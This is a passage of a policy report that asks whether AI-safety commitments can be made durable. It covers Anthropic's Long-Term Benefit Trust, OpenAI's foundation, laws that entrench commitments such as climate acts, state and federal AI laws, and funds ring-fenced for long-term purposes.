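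Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion at the same price. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the fund can give money to non-profits or support the company's mission in other ways. But the fund has no general vote, so it can't make Anthropic more careful. Anyone hoping for a grant from it also has a reason to want the share price to rise.

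### The trust's four seats

Reports before the listing differed on how many directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect. Bilanz, which carried a Wall Street Journal article, reported four of the seven, while the Associated Press reported three directly elected by the trust. According to Zinner, the final prospectus gives the trust four, but one needs extra approval. The trust nominates this director but can't appoint or remove her unless the board's nominating committee agrees, and the founders will probably control that committee, according to Boston 25 News.

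So three directors depend on the trust alone, three depend on the founders, and the seventh has to be acceptable to both. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and the chief executive refuses. The trustees can't give him orders or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need four directors to act. They could replace any of their own three who refused, but they would still need the seventh. If she sided with the founders, the trust would lose by four votes to three and couldn't replace her without the committee's consent. The same consent rule would protect her if she sided with the trust, because the founders couldn't remove her by themselves either.

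An empty seat weakens the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement shortly before the listing, when the trust already had the right to four seats. One of its directors had resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him by 7 October, so for at least four months it didn't use its right to a majority. Each side then had three directors, and under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

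Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment, and choose their own successors after giving notice to the nominating committee. Neither investors nor the founders can vote them out. The trust's share in Anthropic pays nothing, so trustees can't profit through it. This removes one reason to discount a distant harm, though a trustee may still want to avoid a fight with people she will have to work with next year.

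The trust had four members and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None became known for AI safety research. The blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its members may be well suited to spotting a reckless chief executive, but they would probably need outside experts to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

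### Shield or discretion?

Anthropic argues that its directors can put safety first without investors removing them. NDTV Profit reports that the company has told investors its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts the share price in the near term. Anyone who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to complain about a delay. A hostile bidder that thinks it could earn more by taking greater risks also can't take over the company.

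A falling share price can't cost Anthropic's founders control, which protects them from the pressure to meet earnings targets that finance chiefs described in surveys. It can still hurt the company's staff and its ability to raise money.

The critics think the structure moves power from investors to the founders without obliging anyone to be careful. In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, columnist Michael Hiltzik writes that public shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing, and that nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their commitment to safety. He compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

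The trust may not have final authority even over its own powers. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule it if they act together with employees. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. loops had found no such override in the earlier charter, and assumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in its unpublished agreement.

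An override that requires two groups to agree is still a constraint. Many of Anthropic's employees think its strongest internal models are unsafe to release, so they might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. Staff who have pledged more of their stock also have more votes and less personal wealth at stake. But if the founders and staff both want to go ahead, the trust can at most delay them, so it is a better safeguard against investors or one reckless founder than against a mistake that most people in the company share.

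thezvi also concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Within weeks, it had delayed training its next model. The structure left Amodei free to make that choice, but he would have been equally free not to.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019, it set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns and answered to the non-profit's board, which was supposed to put the mission first. In November 2023, the board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

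OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, and no court overturned its decision. The board still lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. They were also due to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, and the board explained its decision badly, so a better-prepared board might have done better.

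In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In October 2025, it turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the stock and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Boston 25 News still described OpenAI as a public benefit corporation in November 2026.

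Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also require the company to halt a release. On paper, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and they give public officials a way to enforce the promise. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, so directors who want to release a model can argue that its benefits serve the mission.

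The foundation also has little independence from the company. When the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. People who approve a release as company directors are unlikely to block it on behalf of the foundation. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have weaker powers, since OpenAI's foundation can replace the company's whole board. The foundation's 26% stake in the company gives it another reason to favour growth, although the money is for charity.

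### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled some large European companies, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for generations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

This is some of the best evidence that ownership can lengthen a company's horizon, but it has two limits. First, founders tend to hand over businesses that are already successful, which might have lasted longer anyway. Second, a company with a long horizon can still harm outsiders, as DuPont did when it polluted its neighbours' water. Danish foundations are often required by their charters to look after the company, so they have a reason to think decades ahead about its survival but not necessarily about such harm.

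Thomsen and the American law professor Henry Hansmann also found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers. They did not measure safety, but a board that shares most of its members with management would probably struggle to judge either safety or financial performance. OpenAI's overlapping boards do poorly by this standard.

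Foundations can use their power over board seats. In October 2025, the chair and six other directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk agreed to leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 77% of the votes. The foundation's chair took over as the company's chair. But the foundation wanted faster change to protect the business, which had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. A safety trust might have to use the same power against the business's interests.

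### When safety is expensive

One reason the Novo Nordisk Foundation succeeded where OpenAI's board failed is that a drug company keeps its factories and patents when people leave. An AI company depends more on a few hundred researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. If Anthropic's trust tried to stop a model that most of the staff wanted to release, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. The trust would be more likely to prevail if it had explained in advance what would make it act, and if rivals had to follow the same rule, so that staff couldn't escape it by changing employers.

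Suppliers can add pressure even without votes. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion of contractual commitments over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not it uses the computers, so a long pause would cut off new income while the bills continued.

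The listing also gave Anthropic more money to withstand a delay. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. At the first year's rate, that would cover the commitments for about 20 months without any revenue, not counting salaries and other costs. Anthropic could therefore easily afford a six-week delay, but probably not a pause of several years. Directors appointed by the trust would have to pay the same bills as the directors they replaced.

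## Can a law bind later governments?

A law can cover every AI developer, unlike a company's charter, but in most democracies a later legislature can repeal it by a simple majority. Britain's Climate Change Act has been in force for eighteen years without any special protection against repeal, while Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. A law's survival depends partly on formal barriers to repeal, but also on who would lose if it were repealed and whether its supporters still hold power.

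### Why one legislature can't usually bind the next

In 1919, the British Parliament set rules for compensating people whose land the state took, and declared that conflicting rules in other Acts would have no effect. A 1925 housing Act gave slum owners less. When one owner, Ellen Street Estates, demanded the 1919 terms, the Court of Appeal ruled in 1934 that Parliament can't restrict later Parliaments in this way, so the newer Act applied.

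In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court held that a legislature may repeal any law that an earlier one had the power to pass. But it held that Georgia couldn't take back land it had sold under a corrupt law, because later buyers had bought it in good faith. A new government can therefore end a policy more easily than it can cancel the property rights and contracts the policy has created.

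The main democratic argument for this is that it leaves voters free to change their minds. Governments that want a policy to last can make repeal harder in several ways.

| Device | How a later government escapes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | It wins a special majority, and sometimes a referendum or the consent of regional governments | The United States adopted Prohibition by constitutional amendment in 1919 and ended it by another in 1933 |
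| Supermajority rule in an ordinary law | It passes a new law by simple majority, unless the constitution protects the rule | A British law of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to approve most early elections |
| Treaty | It gives notice and waits | A country can leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice |
| Duty that courts enforce | It changes the law that creates the duty | British judges have twice ruled ministers' climate plans unlawful |
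| Benefits that people rely on | It takes them away and faces the losers at the next election | Public pensions |

The British election rule failed to bind Parliament in 2019. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, couldn't get two-thirds of MPs to vote for an early election, so Parliament used a simple majority to pass a short Act that set a date for one.

The legal scholar Oren Perez looks for ways to commit later governments without a constitutional rule in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022). He argues that a constitutional rule uses up scarce political capital, can still fail, applies only within one country and may be a poor way to control digital risks such as AI. A climate law can create an independent watchdog. Ministers could weaken the watchdog by cutting its budget or refusing to appoint members, but this would hurt them politically if the public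 respects it.

Perez also thinks that private standards can commit companies to more than the law requires and become harder to weaken when they cite one another. He and a colleague found 472 citations among 41 private regulatory bodies and 92 treaty instruments. These citations show that the standards are connected, but not that companies obey them.

Perez's last suggestion is to build a policy into physical objects or software. A mayor can reverse a predecessor's speed limit with a signature, but has to dig up the road to get rid of speed bumps. A contract written in software could impose a penalty without anyone's further consent. Perez wants any such device to include a way out, because otherwise nobody could correct a mistake.

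### What makes laws last

Downs thought that programmes created during a surge of public concern almost always survive. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested a broader version of that idea in *After Enactment* (2010), which followed every American federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Some programmes ended, and this was more likely when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since they began. A law's supporters therefore can't rely on inertia to preserve it once they lose power.

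In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that major American laws were more likely to be amended later if they passed under divided government, when different parties controlled the presidency and at least part of Congress. One plausible reason is that both sides had accepted compromises they hoped to revise. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so amendment rates don't directly measure whether promises survive.

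In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asks why some American reforms, such as airline deregulation, lasted after enthusiasm for them faded. In 1978, Congress began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares, and it later closed the agency that had controlled them. Airlines then invested in new networks, so going back would have been expensive, and the officials who had run the old system were gone.

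The tax reform of 1986 did not last as well. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and removed many tax breaks. But the groups that had lost their breaks still had lobbyists, and the congressional committees could still restore them. Over the following years, Congress raised the rates and added new exceptions. Similarly, a 1996 farm law was supposed to make farmers less dependent on subsidies, but when crop prices fell two years later, Congress voted for emergency payments.

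Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the groups that supported the old policy and gives other people a reason to invest in the new one. His evidence is a small number of cases, mostly economic reforms, whose outcomes he already knew. Still, his account helps to explain why safety rules are fragile. Many people would benefit from preventing an AI disaster, but most are unaware of it, while the few developers who would save money from repeal are well organised.

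### Britain's Climate Change Act

Only a few MPs voted against the Climate Change Act 2008, which made a minister responsible for cutting Britain's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019, a Conservative government raised the target to 100%, known as net zero, through *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019*.

A target for 2050 would be easy to ignore, so the Act divides the task into shorter periods. Ministers must set a carbon budget, or cap on emissions, for each five-year period and keep emissions below it. They must also prepare policies they believe will meet the budgets. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament each year on progress, and the government must reply.

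The government sets each budget about twelve years before it begins. This gives businesses time to plan, but the ministers who choose a strict budget will probably have left office before anyone has to meet it. The duty to prepare policies partly corrects this by making them explain now how they expect the budget to be met. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans didn't meet its duties under the Act. Ministers had to write new plans, but the judges didn't order any particular cut in emissions.

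The latest budget, for 2038 to 2042, requires a cut of 87% from 1990 levels by 2040. In *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*, Beament reports that the government followed the committee's advice. According to Holder (2026) in *A decisive moment*, MPs approved the budget in June 2026 by a comfortable majority, but the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it.

Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) reports that Britain met its first three carbon budgets and that the committee thinks it is on track to meet the fourth and fifth. By 2025, emissions were about half their 1990 level. Not all of this fall is due to the Act. Emissions were already falling before 2008, gas and wind power have replaced coal, and the financial crisis and the pandemic made some of the budgets easier to meet. Further cuts also look harder.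 Carbon Brief reports that the government has no plan for 17% of the cuts needed to meet Britain's international target for 2030.

The Act protects the target better against ministers than against Parliament. A minister can change the 2050 percentage only if climate science or international law or policy has changed significantly. The minister must also get the committee's advice and win a vote in both Houses. But Parliament can repeal the Act by a simple majority. The House of Lords could delay repeal for about a year, though by convention it doesn't block a promise from the governing party's manifesto.

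For its first seventeen years, the Act survived largely because both main parties supported it, including during fourteen years of Conservative-led government. Conservative support ended in October 2025, when the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. In September 2026, one of her MPs was due to propose a bill abolishing both the Act and the committee, but the party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who supports the Act, thinks the reason may have been procedural, since the MP had just joined Badenoch's team (*The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*).

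Badenoch then made her own promise harder to break. On 27 November, she announced that every Conservative candidate at the next election would have to sign a "candidate covenant" to repeal the Act (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*). She said she didn't want MPs to complain after an election that they hadn't known the plan. The covenant has no legal force, but it would make a later change of mind embarrassing for everyone who signed.

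The next general election is due by August 2029. If the Act is repealed, some of the policies it encouraged may outlast it. Repeal wouldn't by itself cancel the government's long contracts with wind farms, and owners could demand compensation if a later law cancelled them. But repeal would remove the duty to set new budgets and the committee's duty to report on them, so the pressure to plan for the 2040s would be much weaker.

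### Germany's climate ruling

German judges, unlike British judges, can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution. A German law of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but didn't specify later cuts in enough detail. A group of mostly young people challenged it, and in March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the law unconstitutional.

The court started from an estimate of how much more carbon dioxide Germany could emit while still doing its share to limit warming. Under the 2019 law, Germany would use up nearly all of that amount by 2030. People living in the 2030s would then have to cut emissions so drastically that the state might have to restrict almost every part of their lives. The court held that the constitution protects people's freedom over time, so the legislature may not let most of that amount be used up now and leave later generations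 with the restrictions. It also relied on Article 20a, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations.

The court left parliament to choose the path after 2030, with a deadline of the end of 2022. It did not find the 55% target for 2030 too weak. Within months, parliament raised that target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

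The ruling is harder to undo than the British Act, because changing the constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But in 2024, parliament still weakened the rule that each sector, such as transport, had to make up for missing its own yearly target.

A similar case about AI would be difficult to win. The German court could compare a known amount of emissions with an estimated limit, and somebody would almost certainly have to make the remaining cuts. Nobody can measure how much more AI risk a country can take on before it reaches a limit. The German claimants could also point to a constitutional duty to future generations, which the US Constitution doesn't contain.

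### How durable are the AI laws?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, describe each new model's risks when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

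The law makes a published policy partly enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promises the state can enforce may differ from the ones Anthropic is best known for. The fines are also small. A hundred of them would total less than 0.01% of Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion.

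New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The governor negotiated the removal of these provisions before the law could take effect.

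Illinois passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He also says Anthropic helped pass all three.

In each state, the legislature can repeal or amend its law by an ordinary vote, usually with the governor's signature. California has a stronger option that it didn't use for SB 53. When voters there pass a law by ballot initiative, the legislature can't change it without their approval, unless the initiative allows it.

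The European Union's AI Act covers more, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Weakening the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and agreement from the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments.

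These barriers did not prevent a delay to the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), companies now have until December 2027 to comply for most of these systems and until August 2028 for those built into products.

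The delay to the EU's high-risk rules may have been sensible, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But present bias would also produce such a delay, because it lets legislators keep the promise while postponing the burden of meeting it. The high-risk rules are separate from the duties on the most capable models, so the delay doesn't show that the EU has abandoned its rules on catastrophic risk.

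Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI fared worse. The state first postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a weaker version based mainly on notices to the public. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the original, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state rewrote it before any court had ruled. A law seems especially vulnerable before it takes effect, when companies can see what it will cost but nobody has yet benefited from it or invested in complying.

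### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all, which lawyers call pre-emption. A single federal Act could therefore make the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois unenforceable.

Supporters of pre-emption have tried several times to get it through Congress but had not succeeded as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year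 ban, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the existing laws still stand, but federal pressure can stop new ones. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

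The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as the Utah bill. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

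*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December between Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill. Schruers wants one national standard because different state rules are costly to follow, especially for small companies. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to the three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

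Several laws are more durable than one if their survival doesn't depend on the same people. Suppose three state laws each independently have a 10% chance of repeal every year. Each has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that at least one lasts is 72%. Since developers usually offer the same model across the country, one surviving state law could still affect what they do nationwide. Full pre-emption would replace the state laws with a single federal law, which a later Congress could weaken in one vote. A federal minimum would keep the stricter state laws and add a federal one, although courts would have to decide which state laws counted as stricter.

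### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI regulation to the licensing of aircraft. He wanted outside testers to check the most capable models and the government to be able to block their release. His essay of 30 November extends this to training and to use inside the company. It has five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and of using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
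- Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

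In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum and leave states "free to go further in most areas". Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Some of the five elements would be more durable than others. A fixed waiting period leaves little to decide once a model is ready. The power to block a model works only if an official is willing to use it, and that official may be tempted to give way, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. A later president could also appoint officials who never use the power.

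Some critics fear instead that officials would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). David Sacks has made a similar charge of regulatory capture. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism, but he didn't explain in detail how it would work.

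Other critics think the rules would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. Regulators might therefore approve dangerous work and make it look safe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would instead permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

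Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. Anthropic could answer this criticism by supporting a bill with Amodei's five elements. Its public roadmap sets a 15 January deadline for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to Exame (2026).

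Patashnik's work suggests that what makes a law last can also expose it to capture. Once large developers have paid for evaluators and security, they have a reason to oppose repeal, which would let rivals avoid the same costs, but also a reason to shape the law in their own favour. Licensed testing bodies and the state officials who enforce stricter rules could give the law defenders who depend less on the developers.

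Opponents also argue that American rules would help China catch up, and President Trump has cited this to justify lighter regulation. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed a new generation of models by that long, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and repeated waits would add up. The loss might be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited and Chinese developers may progress partly by copying American models. Amodei would also try to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The argument for a waiting period is weaker if those controls fail.

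Any federal bill also faces a possible presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to avoid being blocked in the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be much harder. An override takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. With 56 senators and about 259 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A law passed with that much support would be hard to repeal, since its opponents would normally need 60 senators, but a president who opposed it could leave it unenforced without a vote in Congress.

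## Can money for safety be locked in?

A safety law does little if the agency that enforces it has no money, and a government can cut the agency's budget without repealing the law. Legislators can reserve money for a long-term purpose in several ways, but they have often found it easier to preserve the money than to achieve the purpose. For example, American electricity customers paid fees toward a nuclear waste repository for 31 years. By 2014 the fund held $31 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014), but the government had not opened a repository.

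### Four ways to set money aside

An earmarked levy is a tax or fee whose revenue the law reserves for one use. The people who pay it have a reason to object if the money goes elsewhere. But a legislature can accept a levy and refuse to earmark it. In 1980, Congress adopted President Carter's tax on oil companies' windfall profits but wouldn't dedicate the revenue to an energy security fund, although 85% of people in a Harris survey supported the idea. Eric Patashnik describes the case in *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000).

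A trust fund keeps a levy's proceeds separate, at least in the accounts. US federal trust funds, which handled about 40% of federal spending in 2012, are an accounting mechanism, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury typically spends the cash on other things and credits the fund with government debt. A private trust at a bank gives stronger protection because it holds assets that the government hasn't already spent.

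An advance appropriation lets a legislature approve several years of funding at once. The programme then continues unless legislators vote to take the money back, whereas an ordinary programme stops if they fail to renew its budget.

A bond is money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that a company must provide before it starts something hazardous. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post bonds before surface mining, and the state can use the money to repair the land if a company abandons it. If a company with a hurdle rate of 12% must deposit $1 billion in an account that pays 4%, the deposit costs it $80 million a year in lost returns, compared with $30 million for a company with a hurdle rate of 7%. A high hurdle rate usually makes a company put off safety work, but a bond like this gives it more reason to finish the work and recover its deposit.

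Bonds fail if the money isn't available when it's needed. Regulators let some large coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay from their own assets, and three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's bond would also need a release date. A mining bond can be released once an inspector sees that the land has been restored, but nobody can yet certify that a model will never cause a disaster.

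Patashnik argues that politicians have used trust funds mainly to reduce political uncertainty and constrain decisions far in the future. He concludes that the funds made politicians honour long-term commitments, but were a weak way to save in advance because they didn't set aside real resources. In his view, such funds work best when they harness "the natural incentives of officeholders" rather than override them (*Putting Trust in the US Budget*).

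Spending from the federal Highway Trust Fund continued after the fuel taxes earmarked for it stopped covering its costs, because drivers, builders and state governments all wanted the roads. Congress added $70 billion of general revenue to the fund in 2015, according to GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds*.

### Nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 charged nuclear utilities a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which raised about $750 million a year. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking their used fuel in 1998, according to World Nuclear News' *Zero day for US nuclear waste fee*. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the department could develop.

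The fee continued automatically, but Congress had to approve spending from the fund each year. Nevada fought the repository, and President Obama's administration cut off the project's funding in 2009 after the government had spent about $7 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*. The department kept collecting the fee after the cutoff.

State utility regulators and the nuclear industry's trade association sued in 2010. Power Magazine reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the fee in 2012 and gave the department six months to reassess it. The department's new estimate ran from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, too wide a range to justify any particular fee. FindLaw notes that the department also couldn't use the cost of a different site to defend the fee, because the law allowed only Yucca Mountain. In 2013 the court told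 the department to propose a fee of zero until the government either followed the Act or passed a new plan. Collection stopped in May 2014.

The money is still in the fund, which has grown past $40 billion with interest, but the repository it was meant to pay for hasn't been built. The people who paid the fee could enforce only part of the bargain, because the court could stop the fee but couldn't make Congress build a repository. The narrow earmark also made it hard to spend the money on anything better once Yucca Mountain had stalled. Taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for the fuel the government failed to collect. The damages come from general revenue because another court ruled in 2002 that the government couldn't pay them from the waste fund.

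### Closing nuclear reactors

Funds for dismantling reactors have done better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American owners to show they will be able to pay for this work. Most build up a trust outside their control while the reactor is earning money. They must report its balance at least every two years and make up any shortfall.

When the energy company Entergy closed the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant in December 2014, the plant's decommissioning trust held about $665 million, little more than half of the estimated $1.24 billion cost. Entergy planned to leave the reactor in place for decades while the fund grew. In January 2019, it sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company, which took over the trust and agreed to finish most of the work by 2030. The money stayed reserved for decommissioning after the sale, and the work went ahead despite the initial shortfall.

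These trusts have advantages that the Nuclear Waste Fund lacked. Each covers a known site, and an identifiable owner has a legal duty to clean it up. Engineers know how to do the job, and no legislature has to approve each year's spending. An outside fund can still fall short if costs rise. The British government added about £10.7 billion to its equivalent fund over two years from 2020, mainly because estimated decommissioning costs had risen sharply.

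### Project BioShield

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government wanted drugs and vaccines that had almost no other buyer. A company might spend years developing one and then find that Congress had lost interest. To reassure companies, Project BioShield reserved $5.593 billion for purchases from 2004 to 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), $3.418 billion was available in the first five years, with a limit of $890 million in 2004, and companies got paid only when they delivered a finished product.

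Congress had removed $1.461 billion, or 26%, from the reserve by 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *Project BioShield*) and $2.291 billion, or 41%, by the end (Congressional Research Service, *The Project BioShield Act*). The health department committed nearly all of the rest to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents.

Much of the diverted money went to related work, including pandemic flu preparedness and the later stages of drug development. Funding that development corrected a weakness in the original plan. The first large contract, for $877.5 million of anthrax vaccine, went in 2004 to VaxGen, a small company that had to finance most of the development itself. It fell behind, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Locking the reserve would have protected the purchase money but left this gap in development funding.

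When the ten years ended, the programme returned to yearly budgets. A 2013 law authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years, according to ASPR, the federal preparedness agency that oversees the programme. That averages $560 million a year, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money. Congress provided about $255 million in each of the first two years and raised the amount later. The programme kept its purpose, but companies lost the long guarantee meant to persuade them to invest.

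### Public money for AI safety

Britain has planned further ahead than the United States. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the Conservative government promised to maintain its funding until the end of the decade if it was still needed. The Labour government that followed kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) set out £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 one. DSIT calls its figures a guide and can move money between programmes, so the plan is closer to a published policy than to an advance appropriation.

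In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If it spreads the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year. The Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that get out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

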